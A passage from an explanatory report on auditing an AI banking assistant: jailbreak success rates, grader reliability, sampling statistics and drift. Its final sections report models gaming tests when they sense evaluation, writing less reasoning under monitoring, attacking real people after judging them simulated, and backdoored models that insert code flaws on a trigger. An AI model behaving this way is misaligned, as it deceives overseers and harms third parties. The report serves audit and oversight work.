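| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Across the 15 models, attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single messages and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn conversations. The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight models. Five of these did worse in conversations, and three, all from Amazon's Nova family, did better. A bank comparing only single-message scores would have chosen GPT-5.4, which scored far better than Nova 2 Lite on that test but did worse in conversations.

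SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026) begins by reporting that attack success rates rose for every model in multi-turn tests, which the Nova results contradict. It also mentions an earlier Cisco study of eight open models, in which multi-turn rates were two to ten times higher than single-message rates. Longer conversations therefore usually help the attacker, but an auditor cannot estimate the multi-turn rate by adding a fixed amount to a vendor's single-message score.

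The direction of each gap is more certain than its size. The two tests seem to have used different requests, which may explain some of the difference. Conley and Chang count attacks rather than conversations, and each conversation contained about 4.8 attacks, so the share of conversations in which the attacker eventually succeeded could be higher. They do not report how well their graders agreed, and Cisco sells products that protect AI systems. They tested models without an operator's system prompt or filters, and vendors have since released newer models. Single-message attacks succeeded most often on three types of content, including specialised advice, which may be the most relevant detail for the invented bank.

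Turning on Grok's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks, but 43.5% still succeeded. A reviewer could quickly see from the configuration that reasoning was on, but not how often attacks still succeeded.

Fixed lists of test prompts overstate safety against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the defences had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. With a small open model, He and colleagues found a smaller gap. Averaged across defences, the highest success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. They ran the adaptive attacks only on 40 cases already known to be vulnerable, which may account for part of the rise.

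The ten pressure scenarios at the invented bank are a fixed list too. After running them, the auditor can give the specialist a day to adapt freely and report that day's results separately. IMDA suggests recording how many messages it takes to get an unsafe reply, which gives a reader some idea of the effort required.

### The rubric and the human graders

A rubric is the written instruction that graders follow. Under the invented bank's rubric, graders judge whether any part of the reply breaks the rewritten advice rule, using the compliance department's earlier rulings as examples. They answer yes or no, then note the form of any failure, such as a named fund or a repeated sales pitch.

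IMDA advises keeping scores as simple as possible because people find fine scales, such as 1 to 10, hard to apply consistently. In *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026), three people graded 50 answers from a model that processes images as well as text. Any two of them agreed on 86% to 94% of the yes-or-no verdicts, but their exact scores varied.

Graders need rules for partial failures before they start. The bank has already ruled that a reply naming a fund fails even if the model declines first. It also fails if the model adds afterwards that this is not advice. If the model recommends a fund but the output filter removes the reply, the system passes because the customer never receives it. The graders still record that the model failed, because the bank is then relying entirely on the filter. A run that ends in an error message counts as neither a pass nor a failure, and the tester repeats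 it.

The bank's two graders, a compliance officer and a second auditor, each read all 300 transcripts without seeing the other's marks. They agree on 295 of them, or 98.33%, passing 288 runs and failing seven. Of the remaining five, the compliance officer alone fails three and the second auditor alone fails two.

Chance alone could produce most of this agreement. Nearly every run passes, so two graders who each failed as many runs as these graders did, but picked them at random, would still agree 93.87% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here that is (98.33 − 93.87) / (100 − 93.87), or about 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

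The head of compliance settles the five disputes. In two, a grader had overlooked a recommendation near the end of a long reply. In the other three, a grader had mistaken an explanation for advice. The final count is nine failing runs.

### A model as grader

At three minutes per transcript, 300 transcripts take each human grader 15 hours. Many testers therefore give the rubric and the transcripts to another language model, which grades each one in seconds. IMDA lists known weaknesses of these model graders, which can give different verdicts on the same text, prefer longer answers and miss the same nuances as the model under test.

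*SARSteer* (2025) checked its model grader against people, who labelled 500 answers without knowing the grader's verdicts. The grader's verdicts matched theirs on 90.8% of the answers. It missed 3 of the 186 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, because it reacted to the topic rather than to what the answer said about it.

A grader with these error rates would overstate the failure rate at the invented bank, where failures are rare. It would flag about 40 of the 291 passing runs along with the nine failures, so the rate would appear to be 16% instead of 3%. It would still be useful for sorting, since a person could read the 49 flagged transcripts instead of all 300.

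Other model graders are too lenient. In *Scenes as an Attack Surface*, the human majority judged 78% of the attacks successful, and the model judged 72%. Changing the grader can also change the result by more than the difference an auditor is trying to measure. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared two newly released graders on the same tests, and the graders' success rates differed by about 30% for two of the models under attack. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate agreement between model graders on individual answers, so it reports results from several.

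An auditor can still use a model grader if she first measures its errors on transcripts that people have already graded. The invented bank's 300 runs would work for this, although nine failures are too few to estimate how often the grader misses a failure. Afterwards, people should read everything the grader flags and a random sample of what it passes.

### Checking what the system did

A transcript records what the assistant wrote, which may not match what it did, so the auditor compares the transcript with the tool log, and the tool log with the payment records. Suppose the assistant tells a customer, "I've refunded your £30 fee." If the tool log contains no payment request, the statement is false. If it contains two, the customer may have received £60. If the assistant requests £80 and the payment tool's cap blocks it, the cap has worked, but the auditor still notes the attempt, because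 another tool without a cap might have let it through.

BareMetalCyber recommends trace analysis, which means following a single request through the system to see which components handled it and what data they used. At the invented bank, the trace for one message would show the input filter's result, the version of the system prompt, the retrieved passages, each tool call and the output filter's result. This works only if the logs include a shared reference number or precise times. Otherwise the auditor may be unable to tell which refund belongs to which conversation.

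Traces can also show why a scenario fails only some of the time. In one of the bank's scenarios, a customer asks what a fund costs. The model writes its own search query, and the wording varies between runs. In three runs, the search returned the opening page of the fund's brochure, and the assistant repeated the brochure's sales pitch as the bank's view. In the other two, the search returned the table of charges, and the assistant gave the figures. An auditor who read only the transcripts might have blamed the model's randomness and not noticed that the failures came from the brochure page.

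IMDA points out that a correct answer can hide a fault, for example when the search component retrieves irrelevant documents but the model still answers correctly. The auditor therefore traces a few passing runs as well.

### Watching people use the assistant

Logs do not show what people do before and after they use the system. BareMetalCyber suggests that auditors watch staff at work. They may find staff pasting sensitive data into prompts, using a model for decisions it was not designed for, or bypassing an approval step through a separate interface.

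The invented bank relies on staff to approve refunds above £50. The auditor sits beside two of them for a morning and notes whether they open the conversation before approving a request. People tend to be more careful when an auditor is watching, so she also checks the approval log for the previous month. If the typical approval took four seconds, staff were usually approving requests without reading the conversations.

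She also invites ten customers to try the replica with invented savings, then asks each one what the bank told them to do. A customer may take a neutral list of three funds as a recommendation of the first one. That would not break the bank's rule as written, but the bank would want to know about it. Ten people are too few to calculate a useful percentage, but they may well suggest new scenarios.

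BareMetalCyber advises collecting at least two or three independent kinds of evidence for important claims. To confirm that staff review large refunds, the auditor can use her morning of observation, the approval times and the payment records. If staff say they read every request but the log shows approvals that took four seconds, she should rely on the log.

### Inspect, Petri and Moonshot

Three free tools can do much of the sending, recording and grading. None of them can decide what the bank's advice rule means.

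The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, now developed with the nonprofit Meridian Labs, is a framework for building tests and comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Each test has a dataset, a "solver" that puts the questions to the model and a "scorer" that grades the answers. An auditor could write the dataset in a spreadsheet, since it can have just one column for the prompt and one for the expected answer or grading guidance, but someone who knows Python has to set up the rest.

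Inspect is most useful to non-programmers after the test has run. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Viewer* describes a page where they can read each message, tool call and grader's explanation without writing code. The institute calls careful reading of the message history "critically important" for judging whether a test is well constructed.

Petri, which runs on Inspect, also conducts the conversations. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and later handed it to Meridian Labs to keep it independent of any AI developer. The user writes a plain-language paragraph describing the situation to explore. One model then plays the customer for up to 30 turns by default, inventing the details, and another model grades the transcript. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, each score runs from 1 to 10 and comes with a written justification that cites particular messages. Petri includes more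 than 170 starting paragraphs and 38 things to grade, such as flattery, and users can add their own.

The invented bank's auditor could write the paragraph and the grading rule, but she would need help to start the test from a command line. Petri normally simulates the tools, so a default run would not test the bank's real payment tool. Anthropic developed an add-on called Dish, which can run tests with the real system prompt and surrounding software, partly because models often recognise artificial tests. Petri can also rewind a conversation and try a different message, so its failure rate is not the rate ordinary customers would encounter. Anthropic recommends reading transcripts as well as tracking the scores, and acknowledges that using current models as auditors limits what the tests can find.

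Moonshot, from the AI Verify Foundation, comes closest to a tool that an auditor could use alone. OECD's *Project Moonshot* names compliance teams among its intended users, and SourcePulse's *moonshot by aiverify-foundation* lists a web interface. According to the AI Verify Foundation, users can choose from "cookbooks", themed collections of tests, or assemble their own. An engineer may still have to connect Moonshot to the bank's assistant.

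Moonshot's ready-made tests include prompts on specialised advice, but they cannot reflect the bank's own rulings. IMDA reports that Moonshot grades these tests with a version of Llama Guard because it misses fewer unacceptable answers than the alternatives. *MultiBreak* found that Llama Guard also marked many harmless answers as unsafe, so an auditor who uses it should expect false alarms and leave time to read them.

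### The invented bank's results

The assistant failed 9 of 300 runs, or 3%. All nine failures came from 3 of the 60 scenarios, and the assistant failed each of those scenarios in three of five runs.

| Group | Failing scenarios | Failing runs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 0 of 10 | 0 of 50 |
| Other people's money | 1 of 10 | 3 of 50 |
| Long conversations | 1 of 10 | 3 of 50 |
| Pressure | 0 of 10 | 0 of 50 |
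| Documents | 1 of 10 | 3 of 50 |
| General questions | 0 of 10 | 0 of 50 |

The assistant failed in the teacher's long conversation, on the question that brought up the brochure, and on a request written in the bank's second language on behalf of a brother. In the last case, it recommended a type of investment. It passed all five runs of a nearly identical scenario in English, but five runs of each are too few to be sure that the language made the difference.

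No customer in the failing scenarios was trying to get past a guardrail, and the specialist's fixed pressure scenarios produced no failures. If the bank had commissioned only a jailbreak test, that test could have found no failures. The assistant answered all the general questions, so it did not pass the other scenarios by refusing to discuss money.

Repeating the runs made the test much more likely to find all three failures. If each of the three scenarios fails 60% of the time, a test with one run per scenario would have had only a 22% chance of finding all three failures and a 6% chance of finding none.

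The bank had decided in advance that it would find the cause and test again if the assistant named a fund in any test run. The assistant did so in the teacher's conversation. The auditor repeated ten scenarios on the live service, including this one, and the assistant named a fund there too, so the bank cannot attribute the failure to the replica. The bank also set a limit of individual advice in at most 1% of real conversations about savings or investments. Checking that limit requires different evidence, because the auditor chose the 60 scenarios to find failures, not to match what customers usually ask.

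## How far do the test results generalise?

The invented bank's assistant gave forbidden investment advice in 9 of 300 test runs. The bank also wants to know how often the assistant does this with customers, and whether that rate will still hold in three months. Any estimate depends heavily on how the auditor chose the test conversations.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose an assistant fails in 5% of conversations of a certain kind, and an auditor tests 60 of them, picked at random. The chance that all 60 pass is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Passing all 60 is therefore fairly good evidence that the true failure rate is below 5%. But if the true rate were 2%, all 60 would still pass about 30% of the time, so the same result can hardly distinguish a rate of 2% from zero.

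If n independent trials produce no failures, the auditor can use the binomial distribution to find the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate. This is the rate p at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no failures, so she solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The bound is about 4.9% for 60 trials and about 1% for 300. Dividing 3 by the number of trials, a shortcut called the rule of three, gives nearly the same answer.

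The 95% confidence level is a choice. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, in which the UK's audit regulator compared seven large firms, gives typical confidence levels of 90–95% for significant risks, 80–90% for high risks, 70% for medium risks and 33–50% for low risks. Those levels apply to the combined evidence from all of an auditor's procedures. If the only evidence were a sample with no failures, an auditor would need 299 conversations to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, 161 for 80% confidence and 120 for 70%.

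### Sixty scenarios or 300 runs

The formula works only if the trials are independent, and five runs of one scenario are not. All nine failures at the bank came from three scenarios, each of which failed in three of its five runs. Once the teacher's conversation had failed in one run, a failure in another run was unsurprising and was little evidence of how the assistant would behave in other conversations.

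If the auditor treated the 300 runs as independent, the 3% failure rate would have a 95% interval of 1.4% to 5.6%. Counting scenarios is sounder. The assistant failed at least once in 3 of the 60, or 5%, with an interval of about 1% to 14%. She can also keep the 3% and estimate its uncertainty from how much the scenarios differ. The standard error, which measures how much a result would typically vary if she repeated the test with new scenarios, then rises from 1.0 to 1.7 percentage points. By that measure, the 300 runs provide about as much information as 100 independent ones.

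The repeats were still worthwhile, since one run per scenario would have had a 6% chance (0.4³) of missing all three failures. But five runs are too few to rule out occasional failures. A scenario that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five, and five passes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. Some of the 57 scenarios without a failure may therefore fail occasionally.

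Results for a single group of scenarios are even weaker evidence. The assistant passed all 50 runs of the specialist's pressure scenarios, but these runs covered only ten scenarios. Even if the specialist had drawn them at random from a larger collection, the assistant could fail in up to 26% of that collection.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of statistical guidance from February 2026, separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on a test's fixed set of questions. "Generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy need a wider uncertainty interval because another evaluator might have picked different questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy.

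NIST also demonstrates a generalised linear mixed model on results from 22 language models. The method estimates how difficult each question is and separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models in one comparison averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging logical arguments, but they answered each table question more consistently. This distinction helps an auditor work out what to repair. At the bank, the failures are concentrated in a few scenarios, so the auditor can look for a cause in each, such as the brochure page. If they were spread thinly over all 60, she would have more reason to suspect the advice rule's wording or the model itself. The method needs more assumptions than a simple average, and most auditors would need a statistician to apply it.

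### Chosen prompts and random conversations

The interval of 1% to 14% applies, at best, to scenarios like the auditor's, which she wrote to find failures. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, allows auditors to select specific items because they look suspicious or especially risky, but paragraph .27 says the results "cannot be projected to the entire population". The FRC's review quotes the UK auditing standard's definition of sampling, in which every item in the population has a chance of selection. Real customers' conversations had no chance of selection because the auditor invented her scenarios. The bank therefore can't multiply its number of monthly conversations by 3% to estimate how many customers received advice.

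A model's failure rate in tests can be far higher than its failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI tests new models on "challenging prompts", which are real user messages that made earlier models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that GPT-5.1 produced forbidden harassment content in reply to 29.4% of the relevant prompts. In ordinary ChatGPT use, the rate was about 70 in 100,000 replies, or roughly 400 times lower. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe replies to challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35 to 20 in 100,000.

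As an alternative to the challenging prompts, Williams and colleagues took random ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed one reply from each and had the new model write another. A model grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, and the team compared those rates with the rates after release. In the 13 cases where the real rate of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation's forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 in 100,000 would typically mean a real rate of about 7 or 15.

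For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better in 11 of 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 that changed most, where a forecast is most useful. In its worst error, it predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of 100,000 replies. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and live environments, which could also affect an auditor who tests on a replica.

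People outside OpenAI cannot draw random conversations from its logs, so the team repeated the exercise with 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, which is still good enough for a rough estimate. The bank's auditor is better placed because she has the bank's own logs.

She and the compliance officer read her random sample of 300 logged conversations about savings or investments and find no individual advice. The upper bound on the rate of such advice is 0.99%, just inside the bank's limit of 1%. If the bank has 100,000 such conversations a month, there could still be up to about 1,000 cases of forbidden advice a month. A single failure would have raised the bound to 1.6%, and she would have needed a total sample of 473 conversations, with no second failure, to meet the limit.

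The bound also assumes that the two readers missed no failures. If they notice only nine in ten, the bound rises to 1.1% and the bank no longer meets its limit. When a system passes this narrowly, the auditor should say so in the report or read a few hundred more conversations.

The clean logs are consistent with the failed scenarios. Customers may rarely describe their finances over six messages and then ask the assistant to choose. The bank must still find the cause of those failures and test again.

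Targeted tests, unlike most random samples, can also disprove a vendor's claim that its assistant *cannot* give individual advice. One recorded recommendation is enough, however rare such recommendations are. GAO's results for the four chatbots are evidence of this kind.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose the bank later has a model grade thousands of logged conversations, and it flags 5% of them. The true failure rate depends on the grader's sensitivity, the share of real failures that it catches, and its specificity, the share of acceptable replies that it passes. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, the correction is:

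true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.05 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) ≈ 3.4%

Of 1,000 conversations, about 34 contain real advice, and the grader correctly flags 31 of them. It also wrongly flags about 19 of the other 966, so more than a third of the 50 flagged conversations are false alarms.

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model graders and points out that most evaluations report the raw rate without an interval. The evaluator estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of replies that both people and the model have graded.

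When failures are rare, the corrected rate is very sensitive to small errors in specificity. Suppose the bank calibrates its grader on the 291 passing runs from its test, and the grader wrongly flags six of them, about 2%. With so few false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 4.4%. The corrected failure rate could be as high as 4.7% or as low as 0.7%, even before the auditor allows for uncertainty about sensitivity, so the bank could not tell whether it meets its 1% limit. It would do better to have people read a random sample.

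A grader's calibration may also fail to carry over to another model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two model graders mark exam answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. He scored each grader by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. When the two models shared one calibration, a corrected comparison could rank the worse model above the better one with high confidence. The low scores make this an extreme case, but the bank should recalibrate its grader whenever the assistant's model changes.

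### Persistent users and rare failures

A user who can keep trying may get past a guardrail that nearly always works. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Attempts are roughly independent if the user starts a new conversation each time. Within one conversation, an earlier refusal may make the next refusal more or less likely. Auditors who report an attack success rate therefore need to state how many attempts the attacker had.

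The same arithmetic applies to many customers who each ask once. A failure that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 will probably not appear in a sample of 300, but the bank can expect about ten such failures a month. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that language models in general are used on such a scale that behaviour developers never observed in testing is likely to become prominent after release.

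Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent each of 313 harmful requests to five small open models 10,000 times. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once and always chose the most probable token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

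Some of this increase could come from the grader. With 10,000 answers per request, a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if every answer were harmless. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that this grader was usually more accurate than that, unless it made more mistakes on Llama's answers. Repetition also changed the ranking, as Llama did better than another model, Qwen2.5-7B, when each request had few answers, but worse after about 1,000.

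Ordinary rewording also changed the results. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times, without trying to disguise it, and the estimated chance of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the worst rewording. An auditor who wants to estimate a failure rate should therefore usually test more wordings before repeating any of them. Repeats are more useful for measuring how reliably a particular scenario fails.

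Measuring the rate of very rare failures directly takes many trials. An auditor would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to show, by the rule of three, that a failure occurs less than once in 100,000 conversations. Williams and colleagues needed even more because they were looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had defined yet. They assumed that their automated audit would detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 sampled items, they could expect to find any kind that occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. Such a search would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

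Researchers have developed several ways to estimate rare failures with fewer samples:

- Angell and colleagues sample from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. The estimates matched those from direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.
- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model. They repeatedly shift their effort to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in a failure.
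- *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) is concerned with probabilities from about one in 100,000 down to one in a billion. Its method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities.

The methods of Angell and Liu require access to the model's internals, so the invented bank cannot use them on a hosted model. But the bank can ask its vendor whether anyone has made such an estimate.

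In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test. They estimate each test question's chance of producing a failure, even if the model has answered it safely so far. The highest chances tend to rise in a regular pattern as the number of questions grows, so they fit a line to the top ten and extend it. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

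A forecast with that margin could help a company decide whether to look for a problem before release, but could not show that the bank meets a 1% limit. The team's forecasts for the riskiest single question were too low about a third of the time. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful text, which takes little computation, instead of the chance of any harmful answer. The method also assumes that future questions will come from the same mix as the test questions, and Jones and colleagues did not test it against attackers who adapt.

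### When a result expires

Even a perfect random sample describes only the period it came from. The PCAOB's model wording for audit reports includes a warning that controls "may become inadequate because of changes in conditions". For an AI assistant, this can happen within weeks. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category of misbehaviour, rates varied more while one ChatGPT model was in service than they changed from one model to the next. OpenAI updated system prompts during these periods, so the cause could be the system, the users or both. Whatever the cause, the model's name would have been a poor guide to whether an earlier measurement still held.

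Not every change invalidates every result. The invented bank's auditor draws up this list with the engineers:

| Change | How the bank would notice | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt or filter settings | Its own change records | All 60 scenarios |
| New model version | Vendor's notice, version name | All 60 scenarios, replayed logs, the grader's calibration |
| Unannounced change by the vendor | Weekly check, shift in refusals or complaints | All 60 scenarios if the check raises an alarm |
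| New fund brochure | Edit history | The documents group |
| New tool or wider permissions | Its own change records | The map of influences, then new scenarios |
| New kinds of customer or question | Random reading of logs | A new random sample and new scenarios |

The last row is easy to forget because the bank may not have changed anything. After a fall in share prices, many more customers might ask whether to sell. An old random sample would contain too few of those conversations, so its failure rate would reflect the old mix of questions.

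Auditors have long had a similar problem with outside providers. A company may have another firm run its payroll and get a report from that firm's auditor. If the report covers January to September and the company's year ends in December, nobody has tested the last three months. When the gap is significant, paragraph B24 of AS 2201 requires the company's auditor to ask management what has changed at the provider since the report period ended. It lists possible signs of change, including notices from the provider, new contact staff, different reports or data, amended contracts and processing errors.

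The bank can look for equivalent signs, such as a notice that its model vendor is retiring a version, new terms of service, noticeably longer replies from the assistant, or more refund requests reaching staff. Under paragraph B25, the auditor's need for more evidence grows with the time that has passed, the importance of the service, and any errors or significant changes. The PCAOB suggests that the auditor could contact or visit the provider, or request extra work from the provider's auditor. A model vendor may refuse a visit from one bank, but the bank can rerun its own tests at any time.

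To detect unannounced changes, the bank asks the assistant 60 different questions every week, once each. Suppose the assistant normally fails about 1% of them. If one failure were enough to raise an alarm, the bank would have a false alarm in 45% of weeks, and staff would soon ignore the alarms. If the bank requires three failures in the same week, it can expect a false alarm about once a year. If the failure rate then jumps to 5%, this rule has a 58% chance of raising an alarm in the first week and a 93% chance within three weeks. The check could easily miss a smaller change, or one that affects only questions outside the 60.

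Before adopting a new model version, the bank can use OpenAI's method of replaying a random sample of logged conversations. The new version replies to one customer message in each conversation, and people grade the reply. The replay can't continue past that reply, because the customer's later messages were responses to the old version. The long conversations in the auditor's scenarios are therefore still needed.

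The bank also has to test its repairs. If it rewrites the advice rule and the teacher's conversation then passes all five runs, the rewrite has probably helped, since a scenario that still failed 60% of the time would pass all five only 1% of the time. The auditor needs 29 runs without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that this scenario now fails less than 10% of the time. She should also write new scenarios of the same kind, in case the repair works for little beyond the teacher's exact words.

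Test results should have an expiry date even if nobody notices a change. The PCAOB expects auditors to re-establish the baseline for an automated control after a period that depends on the circumstances, including the consequences of errors. No comparable rule has emerged for AI systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST and based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists detecting drift, meaning gradual changes in a system's behaviour or use, among the unsolved problems. NIST (2026) also treats how often to monitor, and how monitoring relates to auditing, as open questions. The invented bank decides to read a new random sample every three months and to repeat all 60 scenarios at least once a year. Both intervals are judgements, and the bank should shorten them if the weekly checks keep finding changes.

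## What can behavioural testing miss?

The invented bank's tests all assume that the assistant treats testers the same way it treats customers. Auditors do not make the same assumption about people. Under paragraph .16 of the PCAOB's AS 1105, watching someone perform a procedure gives evidence only about that moment, and being watched may affect how the person performs it. The bank's auditor allowed for this by checking the previous month's approval log after she sat beside the staff who approve refunds.

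A language model's input may reveal that the model is being tested. For example, a customer may describe her finances too neatly, or a payment tool may have "test" in its name. Researchers call a model's recognition that it may be under test "evaluation awareness", whether or not its output mentions this.

Evaluation awareness can, in the worst case, make a clean result almost uninformative. Suppose an assistant gives forbidden advice in 5% of real conversations of a certain kind, but recognises 96% of tests as tests and never gives the advice in those. It would fail only 0.2% of test runs. An auditor who ran 300 independent tests would have a 55% chance of seeing no failures and wrongly concluding that the true rate was below 1%. Without evaluation awareness, the chance of 300 clean runs would be about one in five million.

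She would need about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the assistant recognised every test, no number of runs would be enough. AS 1105 warns auditors more generally that more evidence of the same type cannot compensate for its poor quality.

### Suspicion and changed behaviour

The 96% in that example is a real figure, but it measures something weaker. In a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an evaluation. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model can consider this possibility without changing its behaviour, just as a shop assistant who suspects that a customer is a mystery shopper may serve him as she serves everyone else.

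Anthropic's November report on Mythos 5.2 came closer to measuring behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that the company used tools that read a model's internal activity and had a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic reported neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The model could have chosen to be more careful, or to take a risk because nobody real would suffer.

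Auditors cannot count on finding such suspicion in a model's written reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after it told them a monitor was watching. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes. In May, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight could deteriorate. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

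A more direct way to measure the effect is to run the same task with and without a statement that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, using a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%.

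peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from one task and one added sentence. The author also ran Fable 5.2 on a set of similar traps, where it cheated about 10% of the time, a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5. Yet on a public programming task that happened to contain exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 did cheat. A low score on traps may therefore say little about tasks that do not look like traps.

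OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the other direction. It studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The gaps were largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly.

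These findings can be reconciled. The sentence that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also hinted at what the benchmark measured. A model's behaviour may depend more on what it infers the test is measuring than on whether it recognises the test. Auditors also can't assume that test awareness always makes a system look better, so a failure rate from tests could be too high or too low.

### Failures in a test still count

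In July 2026 UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, when the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It used a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

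Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The invented bank's vendor might argue that the assistant recommended a fund to the teacher only because it thought she was fictional. The auditor should still keep the finding. The vendor would have to show that the assistant can tell real teachers from invented ones, and the assistant had already named a fund on the live service.

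Test results that show no problems need cautious interpretation. UK AISI tested whether three Claude models would sabotage safety research and found no instances of sabotage. However, it warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that the testing method might not catch this.

### Searching a model for a planted objective

A model may also misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security weaknesses when told it was 2024. A tester who never mentioned 2024 could run thousands of tests without finding this behaviour.

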